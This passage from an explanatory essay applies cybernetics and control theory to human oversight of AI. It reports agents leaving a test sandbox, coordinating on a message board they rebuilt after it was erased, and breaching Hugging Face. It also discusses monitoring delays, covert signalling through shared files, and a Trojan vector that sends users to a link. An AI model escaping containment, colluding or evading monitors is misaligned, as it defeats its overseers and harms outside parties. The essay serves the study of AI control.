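The sensor supplied about 0.21 bits of information per component, but no rule for flipping or leaving the components can use it to improve the results. The controller needs another action, such as retesting the 18 flagged components. The same arithmetic applies to a human reviewer who is right nine times in ten and overrules an equally accurate machine, at least if their errors are independent.

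A controller can also waste information by overcorrecting in response to a noisy reading. Suppose a room's temperature varies around its target along a bell curve, and the thermometer's errors vary by just as much. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the temperature. If the controller corrects by the full reading, it replaces the original error with the thermometer's error and gains nothing. Touchette and Lloyd show that it should correct by a fraction that depends on how noisy the reading is. In this case the fraction is one half, which removes exactly half a bit of uncertainty about the temperature.

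When every action merely rearranges states, Touchette and Lloyd's limit has the same form as Ashby's. Both limits concern how widely outcomes spread, not whether they are good. The temperature of a room that is always at 35 degrees has no entropy, even if 35 degrees is the wrong temperature. Touchette and Lloyd accept this and regard the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control.

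### Can people control something more complex than themselves?

*Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the same Principia Cybernetica site, requires the regulator's variety to equal or exceed "the variety in the system being regulated". If that is right, there is a simple argument that people cannot control an advanced AI system, because it can be in more states than any person can tell apart and do more things than any person can respond to. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and he cites the law among his supporting results from control theory.

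A controller does not have to match all the variety of the system it controls. The air in an ordinary room contains more than 10²⁶ molecules, with a vast number of possible arrangements, yet a thermostat with two settings keeps the room comfortable. Ashby's table has rows only for disturbances that affect the outcome, and nearly all the arrangements of the molecules give the same temperature. His argument supports the more careful statement in the same entry, that the available information limits the amount of appropriate selection.

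How much of a machine's variety matters depends on what people want from it. Suppose a company wants an AI system never to send customer records outside its network. Most of what the system computes is irrelevant, and cutting the connection stops every attempt in the same way. If the company wants the system's medical advice to be correct, almost every difference between patients matters, and a person checking the answers needs far more information.

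Stopping a complex machine takes much less variety than steering it. A working off switch, like a reset button, brings every state of the machine to the same one, so the operator does not need a different response for each. The decision to press it is a yes or no, which carries at most one bit. However, a machine that is off does no useful work, and deciding correctly whether to press the switch can require observing much more than one bit, as in Wiener's bottle factory.

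People can also reduce a system's variety by restricting what it can do, as Samuel did by allowing his checkers program only legal moves. An AI system that may only answer yes or no delivers at most one bit per answer, however much computation it uses. Such restrictions usually make a system less useful, and even a one-bit answer can do harm if it is wrong and someone acts on it.

Other machines can handle much of the remaining variety. A person who sets a thermostat makes one choice, and the thermostat then responds to the weather all winter so that the person doesn't have to. The person still has to know whether the thermostat is working, just as an overseer who uses one AI system to check another has to know whether the checking system is working. If the two systems make the same mistakes, the second is a less useful check than it appears. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo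 and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the business market for language model APIs in late 2025, and they warn that failures in these services could spread to many firms at once.

A better argument for Yampolskiy's position needs more than Ashby's law. Ashby's table lists every disturbance before the game begins, and the weather doesn't adapt to exploit a heater's weaknesses. A capable machine with aims of its own might look for the disturbance its controls handle worst, or find one that nobody had listed. Cutting one connection would then give no protection against a route that its designers overlooked. This is a good reason to expect that the relevant variety of an advanced AI system could be very large, which doesn't follow from the machine's complexity alone. The law shows that some harmful outcomes will get through if more kinds of failure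 matter than people and their tools can tell apart, and no single response covers several of them. It doesn't show that every way of restricting such a machine will fail.

### What a system can do and what it will do

Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. They argue that only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but the room will still get cold if the owner has set the heater never to run at full power. Their paper also mentions the Swiss air force, which in 2014 operated only in business hours and had to call on France and Italy when an incident occurred outside those hours.

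The entropy form is consistent with them, because a response that the controller never makes adds nothing to the mutual information between response and disturbance. This matters for human oversight because a company may give an employee the authority to stop an AI system but also make it clear that using it would end the employee's career. The stop button is then part of the employee's intrinsic variety but hardly part of the effective variety.

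They use "variety" more loosely than Ashby does, though. They count heating power, speed and reach, while Ashby counts distinguishable options. The heater with a thousand feeble settings has plenty of variety in his sense but too little capacity in theirs. Their broader notion helps find faults in organisations, but it provides no number to put into the inequality.

One definition of control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Besides requisite variety, this takes the ability to change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and subsystems whose goals do not conflict with the larger system's. Control in this sense does not require command of every part, just as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep.

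On this definition, people can lose control even if no AI system gains it, is superintelligent or seeks power. AI can reduce what people are able to do. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which participants who had worked on fractions with an AI assistant solved 57 per cent of the test problems after losing it, compared with 73 per cent for those who had never had one. AI can also multiply the disturbances. A court that can examine one doubtful piece of evidence may not cope with a large number of fakes, because they take much less work to produce than to check.

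They conclude that loss of control is common and comes in degrees, so any claim about it should specify who has lost control and at what level. They think the aim should be systems in which people can recover from a failure before it spreads, since aiming for a world without such failures is pointless. They do not expect any single safeguard to make such recovery possible.

This is sensible advice for courts, companies and hospitals, but it only partly answers Yampolskiy. By this definition, a person who misses a train has lost some control, so it is easy to show that loss of control already happens and is usually survivable. Yampolskiy worries about a loss from which nobody recovers. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that, in an extreme case, AI could bring more variety into the world than any human system can handle, and that their approach focuses on strengthening human institutions rather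 than constraining such an AI.

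## How quickly must the information arrive?

Ashby's game lasts one round, so his count covers only the bits the controller needs to pick one column. Most machines keep running, and some move further from the goal the longer they go uncorrected. The controller of such a machine needs a steady supply of information, and the data-rate theorem from control theory gives the minimum rate. The theorem quantifies part of Wiener's worry about people and machines that work at different speeds.

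### A system that doubles its errors

A broom balanced upright on a palm is unstable. Any tilt makes it fall, and it falls faster the further it tilts, unless the hand moves to correct it. The simplest model of an unstable system has a state x that is a single number, with zero as the goal. In each step

next x = a·x + w − u

where a is the growth factor, w is the disturbance and u is the controller's correction. If a is ½, old errors fade without help. If a is 2, an uncorrected error of 1 becomes 2, then 4, then 8. Stabilising the system means keeping x within some limit for good, which is easier than holding it at zero.

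Suppose a sensor measures x exactly but can send the controller only one of M different messages per step, which is log₂ M bits. Before a message arrives, the controller knows only that x lies in some interval of length L. The message can at best divide that interval into M equal parts and name the right one, which leaves a length of L/M. Unequal parts would not help, because x might lie in one of the longer ones. The system then stretches what is left by a factor of a, and a disturbance that can fall anywhere in a range of length W adds W. The correction moves the interval back towards zero but cannot shorten it. The new length is therefore

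next L = (a/M)·L + W

If M is greater than a, the length settles at W/(1 − a/M). Otherwise it grows without limit. So the data rate, log₂ M, must be more than log₂ a.

When the state doubles each step, one bit per step is not quite enough. The message halves the interval and the system doubles it again, so the W added at each step accumulates. With three possible messages per step, or 1.58 bits, the length settles at 3W. When the state grows eightfold each step, three bits fail in the same way, while nine possible messages, or 3.17 bits, hold the length at 9W.

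*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that three and nine messages are still enough when the disturbances have no maximum size, provided that very large ones are rare enough. A sensor with a fixed range fails in that case, however many messages it has, because a disturbance eventually throws the state far outside the range. The paper's controller therefore uses an occasional message to check whether the state is still in the expected interval. If not, the controller stops correcting and searches larger and larger intervals until it finds the state again.

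Most systems need several numbers to describe their state. A linear system usually has certain directions in which the state grows or shrinks by a fixed factor each step, and these factors are its eigenvalues. (Some can be complex numbers, in which case their magnitudes matter.) The general theorem adds up the cost of every direction that grows:

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, over all eigenvalues with |λᵢ| > 1

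A system with eigenvalues 2, 8 and ½ needs more than 1 + 3 = 4 bits a step. The third direction adds nothing to the required rate because its errors shrink by themselves, and a thousand more like it would add nothing either. The rate depends on how fast errors grow, not on complexity alone. If the errors double every hour, the controller needs more than one bit an hour, and if they double every minute, it needs more than 60 bits an hour.

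The engineers Wing Shing Wong and Roger Brockett found in the late 1990s that such systems have a critical data rate. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, proved general versions of this result over the next few years.

### When the line loses messages

These results assume that every message arrives intact. The Shannon capacity of a noisy line is the highest rate at which it can deliver bits with errors as rare as the user likes. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, explain why a line may be inadequate even if its capacity exceeds the rate in the theorem.

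Suppose the state doubles each step and the line loses 40% of messages at random. Each message that arrives carries 1,000 bits, enough for the controller to bring the state almost back to zero. The capacity is 600 bits a step, 600 times the minimum required by the theorem. The line loses k messages in a row with probability 0.4ᵏ, and during that gap the error grows by a factor of 2ᵏ. The product is 0.8ᵏ, which shrinks as k increases, so the average error stays bounded. But the squared error grows by a factor of 4ᵏ, faster than the probability falls. That product is 1.6ᵏ, which grows with k, so the average squared error has no bound.

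A wrong message can do the same harm as a missing one. Ordinary codes decode each block of data once and accept a tiny chance of a permanent mistake. In an unstable system, the error caused by such a mistake eventually grows past any limit. The receiver therefore has to keep revising its estimates of earlier bits while the system runs, and the chance that a bit is still wrong after d steps must fall roughly as fast as 2^(−αd). For a state that doubles at each step, α has to be about 1 to bound the average error and about 2 to bound the average squared error. Sahai and Mitter call the highest rate that a line can sustain under this requirement its anytime capacity, since the controller may have to act on its best estimate at any time.

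Their example has two independent parts, which grow by about 27 per cent and 3.5 per cent a step. Together they need about 0.39 bits a step. The line loses each bit with probability 0.4, so its ordinary capacity is 0.6 bits, well above what they need. The sender puts all the bits in one queue and repeats each until it gets through. If the aim is to bound the average cube of the error, which penalises rare large errors heavily, the line can carry only about 0.38 bits a step with the reliability that the faster part needs. This is less than the required 0.39, so control fails. Sending the bits about the faster part first achieves the aim on the same line.

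### What a late reading costs

A communication line that adds no errors can still deliver readings late. Suppose the state doubles each step and the controller receives a reading, accurate to within a millimetre, ten steps late. The controller can estimate the current state from that reading and the corrections it has made since. But any error in the reading has doubled ten times, making it 1,024 times larger, so the estimate is accurate only to within about a metre.

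| Growth factor per step | Bits needed per step | Reading error after 5 steps | Reading error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | × 0.59 | × 0.35 |
| 1.1 | more than 0.14 | × 1.6 | × 2.6 |
| 2 | more than 1 | × 32 | × 1,024 |
| 8 | more than 3 | × 32,768 | × 1.07 billion |

Ten extra bits of precision in each reading would make up for the factor of 1,024. They would not help with disturbances that struck after the sensor took the reading, because the reading contains no information about them. Together, these disturbances can have up to 1,023 times the effect of a single one.

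Kostina and colleagues extend their result to systems with a constant delay, so such a delay does not make control impossible in theory. The state stays within a limit, but the limit can be very large. A limit a thousand times wider may be useless for a real system, because a broom that has tilted too far will fall whatever the hand does.

### From brooms to AI agents

The basic theorem assumes that the controller has an exact model of how the system will move, but nobody knows the growth factor of an AI agent, or whether it has one. In *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, Okano and Ishii (2018) calculated how much more information the controller needs when the model is uncertain. If a system is known to grow by a factor of 2.9 each step, three possible messages per step are enough. If the factor could be anything between 1.1 and 2.9, their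 formula requires five, even though the maximum is still 2.9.

When a controller doesn't know exactly how fast errors grow, more data helps only up to a point. Suppose each step multiplies the error by a factor somewhere between 2 and 4. A controller that measures the error perfectly and assumes a factor of 3 can still be left with an error as large as the original, so it may make no progress. Okano and Ishii's controller does not learn the factor from experience, and one that did might do better if the factor stayed constant. Even so, an overseer who doesn't understand how an agent behaves cannot always compensate by reading its logs faster.

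The theorems also assume that the system has no strategy. Sahai and Mitter allow any disturbance within a fixed size, including the worst possible one, so their result covers a hostile disturbance of limited size. It doesn't cover a machine that changes its behaviour when it notices that someone is watching, or one that interferes with the sensor. In the theorems, engineers design the sensor to send the controller the most useful bits, whereas the overseer of an AI agent often relies on records that the agent helped to write.

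So nobody should calculate a required number of bits per hour for supervising an agent. But the distinction between errors that fade and errors that compound still applies. An agent that drafts a letter and waits for approval can wait all week, because its mistakes don't grow in the meantime. An agent that builds on its own earlier results, or passes them to other agents, can turn a small mistake into a large one before the next review.

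### The Hugging Face attack as a case of delay

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents in the test left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the times below come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to unexpected agent activity, and they let the test continue |
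| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage, and staff make repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Most of the agents stop running |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A third alert at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the test runs |
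| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

More than eight days passed between the first exposure of Hugging Face's data and the third alert. Staff then took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. An instant response on 19 July would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because the attack had been over for six days. The alert concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI recognised the connection to the attack only after comparing findings with Hugging Face.

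OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack. Some outside process probably ended most of the runs on 12 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of that AI evaluation organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators don't know what the process was.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages on a board they had set up themselves. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. A person reading one item a minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 days to read all the posts. The investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

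The activity also grew unevenly. The board had 53 agents after three hours and 76 after six, so anyone extrapolating from those figures would have expected growth to slow. But on 11 July, after one agent reported a breakthrough, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access in several places. Someone who reviewed the logs once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

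But OpenAI had had several warnings, so a shortage of data was not the main problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. The leaders who dealt with the incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance, so the information had not reached the people who could have acted on it.

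OpenAI also had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but hard to assess from outside, because OpenAI reviewed the incident using monitors it had improved with hindsight, and METR did not examine the company's remedies.

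### Ways to gain time

If harm grows by doubling, slowing its growth helps more than detecting it slightly sooner. Suppose harm doubles every hour and becomes irreparable at 1,000 times the size that sets off an alarm. The overseers then have about ten hours. Making the alarm twice as sensitive gives them about 11 hours, while slowing the doubling time to two hours gives them about 20. Companies can slow agents down by running fewer at once (OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in these tests), limiting how often they may call outside services, or requiring approval before they receive new permissions. These measures also slow down all the useful work.

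Reversible actions also help, because an overseer who can undo a mistake does not have to catch it before it happens. But undoing the damage doesn't remove its cause. OpenAI erased the agents' message board when it rebuilt an internal service on 6 July, and by 8 July the agents had started another. Some harm also can't be undone. Hugging Face could cancel a stolen password, but it could not delete the agents' copies of its private files.

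When neither approach gives people enough time, they can leave the fast corrections to an automatic controller, as the owner of a thermostat does, and keep the slower decisions for themselves. The controller might cut off an agent as soon as the agent contacts a forbidden address, while a person decides which addresses to forbid. OpenAI has adopted a version of this arrangement. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false.

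This reverses the default of 27 June, when the staff on call let the test continue. Uncertainty is now a reason to stop, so staff need less information to act. The two stages can still take an hour, in which agents would post about 400 messages at the early pace of the July message board. OpenAI says it ultimately wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. That would be faster, but every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work, so it makes most sense where an interruption would do much less harm than it might prevent.

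Public regulators work on an even slower loop. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents effectively or intervene in their actions. But a regulator that reads periodic reports can still require a company to have a fast automatic controller and check afterwards whether it worked.

Splitting the work this way creates a new danger, because if the automatic controller fails, the person must take over a fast loop that they were too slow to run in the first place. The safer design stops the machine when the controller fails or the person doesn't respond. OpenAI is building a system that would end a test if paged staff don't answer within a short time.

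## When can a machine's internal state be worked out from outside?

Readings that arrive quickly enough can still leave out facts that a controller needs, because a sensor measures only part of what goes on inside a machine. The controller has to infer the rest. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby discussed this as the problem of the black box. An electrical engineer receives a sealed box with terminals for input and output. He can apply any voltages he likes and measure what comes out, then has to deduce what he can about the contents. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret, sealed bombsight became defective and someone had to decide without opening it whether to repair it or scrap it.

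### What experiments on a sealed box can show

The experimenter records the box's inputs and outputs in order of time. Ashby concludes that whatever anyone can learn about the box comes from re-coding this record, "all that, and nothing more". In one of his examples, a box has two input settings and four output states. The experimenter takes 17 readings, then tabulates which state followed each combination of setting and state. If the same state always followed a given combination, the experimenter can use the table to predict what the box will do next. A full table takes at least one observation per combination, so a box with 10 settings and 1,000 states needs at least 10,000 observations.

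Some of the table may stay empty because a machine can't always be returned to an earlier state. In Ashby's record, one of the four states appears at the start and no setting ever brings it back. An enemy mine may explode while someone is investigating it. An animal that learns during an experiment can't return to its untrained condition, although a psychologist studying the species can use another animal. Software is easier to reset because engineers can restore a saved copy, but they can't undo what the software has already changed in the world.

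Even a full table of a machine's inputs and outputs doesn't reveal its mechanism. Ashby describes a wheel that is driven through a spring and turns in a trough of liquid, and an electrical circuit with suitably matched components. If the middle of each machine is covered, an experimenter can't tell them apart with any sequence of inputs. He knows such a box only up to isomorphism, meaning he knows the pattern of its changes but not what its parts are. This is enough to predict and control the box under the conditions he has tested, but not to predict what will happen when a part wears out, since a spring and a circuit fail in different ways.

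### When some of the dials are missing

So far the experimenter could read the whole state from the output, but he can't do this with Ashby's pendulum. It is 40 cm long, and a recorder logs its angle every quarter of a second. When the experimenter releases it at 30 degrees, it is at 10 degrees after one interval and at −24 after two. But when he releases it at 10 degrees, it is at 3 after one interval. The same angle leads to different results because the pendulum was already moving at 10 degrees in the first case and was at rest in the second. To predict the motion, he needs to know the angular velocity as well as the angle.

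Past readings can make up for a variable that an observer can't measure directly. For example, two angles taken a short time apart show how fast the pendulum is swinging. Ashby generalizes this: an observer who can't see part of a determinate system may be able to predict it again by taking its history into account. In his example, a visitor at a friend's house sees the dog run to a corner and cringe as a car goes past. The visitor can't explain this until he learns that a car ran the dog over six months ago. Someone who could read the trace that the accident left in the dog's brain would not need to know about the accident to explain the behavior.

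Ashby adds that predicting a system with n degrees of freedom generally takes at least n observations. But n observations are not enough if the hidden part doesn't affect anything the observer can measure.

### Kalman's test

Kalman's idea of observability gives an exact condition. A system is observable if its outputs and known inputs over some finite time are enough to determine its starting state. Unlike Ashby's experimenter, Kalman's observer already knows the equations of the system and lacks only the state. For a linear system the equations are

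next x = A·x + B·u

y = C·x

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers, u is the input and y is the output. The matrices A, B and C are tables of fixed numbers. A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the input affects it, and C what the sensor measures. The observer knows the inputs and can subtract their effects. This leaves C·x from the first reading, C·A·x from the second, C·A²·x from the third, and so on, so each reading gives an equation for the unknown starting state x.

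Stacking C, C·A and so on up to C·Aⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. The system is observable if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning it has n rows none of which is a linear combination of the others. Observing the output for longer doesn't help if the system fails this test, because every later row is a linear combination of rows already in the matrix.

The state of an object moving along a line at constant speed is its position and speed, and each second its position increases by its speed. The table gives the two observability matrices. The numbers in each pair show how much the starting position and starting speed contribute to that reading.

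| Reading | If the sensor measures position | If the sensor measures speed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1  0 | 0  1 |
| One second later | 1  1 | 0  1 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |

Suppose an object moves at constant speed. An observer who measures its position as 3 metres and, one second later, as 5 metres can work out that it started at 3 metres and moves at 2 metres a second. An observer who measures only its speed can't work out where it is, however many readings they take. In that case the second row of the observability matrix repeats the first, and both have a zero for position, so position never enters the equations.

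*When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) gives an equivalent test based on the eigenvectors of A, which are patterns of the state that only grow, shrink or stay the same from step to step. The system is observable if the sensor gives a nonzero reading for every eigenvector. For the moving object, the only such pattern is an object at rest away from the origin. A speed sensor always reads zero for this pattern, so the system is observable with a position sensor but not with a speed sensor.

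Under reasonable assumptions, the heat stored in the heated room's walls can be worked out from the room's air temperature, because a room with warm walls cools more slowly once the heater is off.

The test gives a yes or no answer and does not account for sensor error. If each position reading is accurate to within a centimetre, two readings a second apart can give a speed that is wrong by up to 2 centimetres a second. Readings ten seconds apart reduce that to 0.2, provided the speed has not changed. An observable state may therefore take too long to work out accurately.

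### Running a copy of the system

In 1964 the American engineer David Luenberger described a device that works out the state as the system runs. It is called a state observer, and it is a simulated copy of the system that receives the same inputs. At each step it predicts the sensor reading, compares the prediction with the real one, and corrects itself by a multiple of the difference:

next estimate = A·estimate + B·u + L·(y − C·estimate)

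L holds the correction gains. Suppose the moving object starts at 3 metres with a speed of 2 metres a second, and the observer initially estimates both as zero. For every metre of prediction error, the observer adds 2 metres to its estimate of the next position and 1 metre a second to its estimate of the next speed.

| Time (seconds) | True position and speed | Estimated position and speed | Prediction error |
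|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 and 2 | 6 and 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 7 and 2 | 7 and 2 | 0 |

After two seconds the estimate is exactly right, although no sensor measured the speed. Gains this high also copy sensor noise into the estimate, since a one-metre error in the reading shifts the next position estimate by two metres. The Kalman filter, published in 1960, is an observer whose gains balance sensor noise against random disturbances to the system.

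The method depends on having the right model. If the object actually speeds up by 1 metre a second every second, the same observer's estimates settle 1 metre behind the true position and 2 metres a second below the true speed. The prediction error then stays at 1 metre instead of falling to zero, so a controller can detect that its model is wrong even when it can't identify the mistake.

### Hidden parts that die away

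An observer that has only a speed sensor cannot correct an error in its position estimate, whatever gains it uses. If its first guess is 5 metres out, it stays 5 metres out. When ships and aircraft navigate by adding up their own motion, errors in the measured speed also make the position error grow. A speed reading that is 0.1 metres a second too high puts the estimate 360 metres out after an hour, so navigators also need occasional fixes on their position.

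Other hidden parts are harmless. Suppose a closed bedroom has no effect on the kitchen thermometer and loses half of its excess heat every hour. An observer whose estimate of the bedroom temperature starts 8 degrees off will be 4 degrees off after an hour and 1 degree off after three, without measuring the bedroom. Engineers call a system detectable if every part that its outputs do not reveal dies away this way. Detectability is weaker than observability, but it is enough for an observer's error to shrink to zero.

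The bedroom estimate stays good only if nothing unexpected happens there. If someone opens the window, the observer can't detect it. A hidden part of the state that grows is far worse, because the error can keep doubling while the readings look perfect. The data-rate theorem sets a minimum bit rate for each growing direction, but those bits must carry information about that direction, so sending the same readings faster doesn't help.

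### Estimating and acting

A controller usually needs the state in order to choose its action, so an engineer has to design both an observer and a rule for acting. For linear systems with an accurate model, the separation principle allows two engineers to do these jobs independently. The system and its copy receive the same control input, so the input cancels when one subtracts the copy's state from the real one. The remaining error follows

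next error = (A − L·C)·error

which doesn't contain the control rule at all. One engineer can choose L to make this error shrink, and the other can choose the actions as if the state were known exactly. If each part is stable, so is the combination. A stronger form of the principle applies when the noise follows a bell curve and the cost is the average of squared errors and squared effort. The best controller is then a Kalman filter followed by the rule that would be best with perfect knowledge.

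Separation does not generally hold for nonlinear systems, because an action can change how much the controller learns. Wiener's driver on the icy road turned the wheel slightly to find out how the car would respond. In a linear system with a known model, that turn would move the car and its simulated copy equally, so the driver would learn nothing from it.

It can also fail in a linear system with two controllers that have different information. Hans Witsenhausen constructed the standard example in 1968. A number starts at a random value, typically about 5 away from zero. The first controller observes it exactly and can shift it, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second controller can shift the result without penalty, but observes it with a random error of about 1. The goal is to leave the number close to zero while keeping the first controller's penalty low, and the controllers can't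 communicate.

Suppose each squared unit of the first controller's effort adds 0.04 to a total penalty, and each squared unit left at the end adds 1. If both controllers respond in proportion to their measurements, the lowest average penalty they can achieve is about 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, the second only has to distinguish 5 from −5. An error of 1 hardly ever prevents this, so the second controller can remove the number almost exactly. The average penalty falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from the first controller's effort.

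The first controller's shift thus serves as a message. Other rules do better still, and nobody has proved which is best. Witsenhausen's example shows that blocking messages between agents may not stop them from communicating if they can all change the same files. An overseer who judges each action only by its direct effect could miss the signal. The example has two idealised controllers that share a goal, so it is not evidence that AI agents signal this way.

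### Are language models observable?

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), Liu, Soatto and colleagues asked whether the text a language model produces is enough to determine its state. They published a revised version as *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025). They study transformers, the usual design for language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model takes a window of the most recent tokens, up to a fixed number c, and scores every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks the next token, which joins the window as the oldest one drops out.

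The window of c tokens is the state. The activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its scores, depend only on the window and the network's fixed weights, so someone who has both can recompute them.

Their first theorem is that a reader can reconstruct the last t tokens of the context window after t tokens of output, and the whole window after c tokens. The proof is short because the model copies its output into its state. With a window of 1,000 tokens and 300 tokens of output, the reader knows the last 300. If he also wrote the original prompt and nobody added anything, he knows the entire window from the start. A prompt he has not seen is like the heat in the closed bedroom, except that it disappears completely once newer tokens have pushed it out of the context window.

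Providers of AI services often add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user may not see. Liu and colleagues model this as an extra token that stays in place while the others shift out. The hidden part of the state now never disappears, and two different states can produce the same text.

They tested this with two openly available models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. The user's prompt came from a set of film-review sentences, the hidden prompt was one of 100 single tokens, and the model always chose the highest-scoring token. After up to 100 tokens of output, the largest group of hidden prompts with identical outputs contained about 35 per cent of the hidden prompts for GPT-2 and 20 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B. They then optimised the user's prompt to make the outputs differ. In a test on GPT-2 with 1,000 hidden tokens, this reduced the largest group to about ten tokens, or 1 per cent. The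 researchers leave open whether a better prompt could separate all of them.

These percentages are a poor guide to current services, which use far larger models and much longer system prompts. A more useful result is that identical text so far doesn't guarantee identical text later. The team optimised a hidden vector, a list of numbers that corresponds to no word, to act as a Trojan horse in LLaMA-2-7B. When a user asked whether large language models are dangerous, the model gave the same first sentence as it did without the vector, but then sent the user to a web link. The team found such vectors in less than ten minutes on old graphics cards.

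### Models that reason without text

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without writing tokens, by feeding a vector straight back into the network instead of first turning it into a word. Liu and colleagues include this kind of feedback in their analysis and state that such a model may be neither observable nor reconstructible. Suppose, for example, that the vector has two numbers, the first of which determines the word on the screen, while the second affects only its own next value. The second can go through any calculation without changing the text.

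This conclusion depends on what the observer can record. The first theorem allows any deterministic rule for turning the output vector into the next input, so anyone who knows the rule and records every vector can still reconstruct the state. The conclusion can therefore apply only to someone who reads just the words. The result also shows only that such a model can exist, and doesn't show that any trained model hides its reasoning.

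Mamba, another design, keeps a hidden state that is separate from its text. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies Kalman's definition, under which the model is observable if its inputs and outputs over a finite time determine its initial hidden state. It also measures degrees of observability with a matrix called the observability Gramian, whose small eigenvalues correspond to parts of the state that are hard to observe. The outputs in this analysis are the scores for every possible next token, which contain much more information than the token a user reads. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits.

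Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, make a broader claim about supervisors who see only text. They imagine a user who asks what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. But a plausible reply looks the same in both cases to a supervisor who lacks the resources to check it. He therefore gives it the same reward, and training on his rewards can't teach the model to treat the cases differently. The argument is sound for replies that nobody ever checks, but it doesn't apply if the supervisor fully checks even a sample of them.

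Mason and Anand go too far when they say that their impossibility result also holds for models with hidden reasoning or access to outside documents, as long as the models output only text. The proof assumes that the model's answer depends only on the question, but a model that has searched for the study has more information than that. They concede this later, when they say that a model with retrieved documents could in theory behave differently in the two cases.

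Their experiments suggest that text is a poor but still useful sensor. They asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers, and the models tended to report more confidence when they were wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36 as a predictor of correct answers. Like the sensor that is always wrong, confidence can be read in reverse, which would raise the score to between 0.64 and 0.72 if the pattern held for new questions.

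Mason and Anand prefer to measure the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which most users don't see. This measure scored 0.757 and, for the same amount of checking, caught 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points more errors than the text-based methods. For citations the signal reversed, because the models generated invented references with more confidence than real ones, so entropy isn't a direct measure of honesty.

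### Having the state is not the same as understanding it

Unlike Ashby's experimenter, an AI developer can open the box. Liu and colleagues point out that the designer of a language model can measure every aspect of it. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every token, so a 500-token answer involves about 65 million numbers, not counting the intermediate results inside the layers. The developer can store all of them and knows the equations that produced them.

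Kalman's observability problem is then solved, because none of the state is missing. But his test rests on the assumption that the engineer already knows what the numbers mean. When an observer recovers the state of the moving object, the first number is its position and the second is its speed. Nobody has labelled the 4,096 numbers in a layer, so a developer who sees that one of them is 0.7 may have no idea whether it relates to a fact, a plan or a rule of grammar.

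Ashby anticipated part of this difficulty with the example of a scientist who wants to know what a cluster with a great many components will do. A complete answer would fill many volumes with numerical tables, which the scientist would then realise he did not want. He usually wants to know something simple, such as whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc. An overseer's question may be just as short, such as whether a model believes what it has just written. This question is harder because there is no agreed description of a belief in terms of activations, whereas everyone agrees on what a ball looks like.

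Some interpretability researchers are trying to supply such descriptions. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) give a model a text saying that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, and try to decode the statement that Greg works as a nurse from the model's activations. They start from the hypothesis that models represent their context faithfully internally even when their answers are unfaithful. If that hypothesis is false for some model, the model's developer could decode a clear statement from a complete record of its activations and still be misled.

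## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

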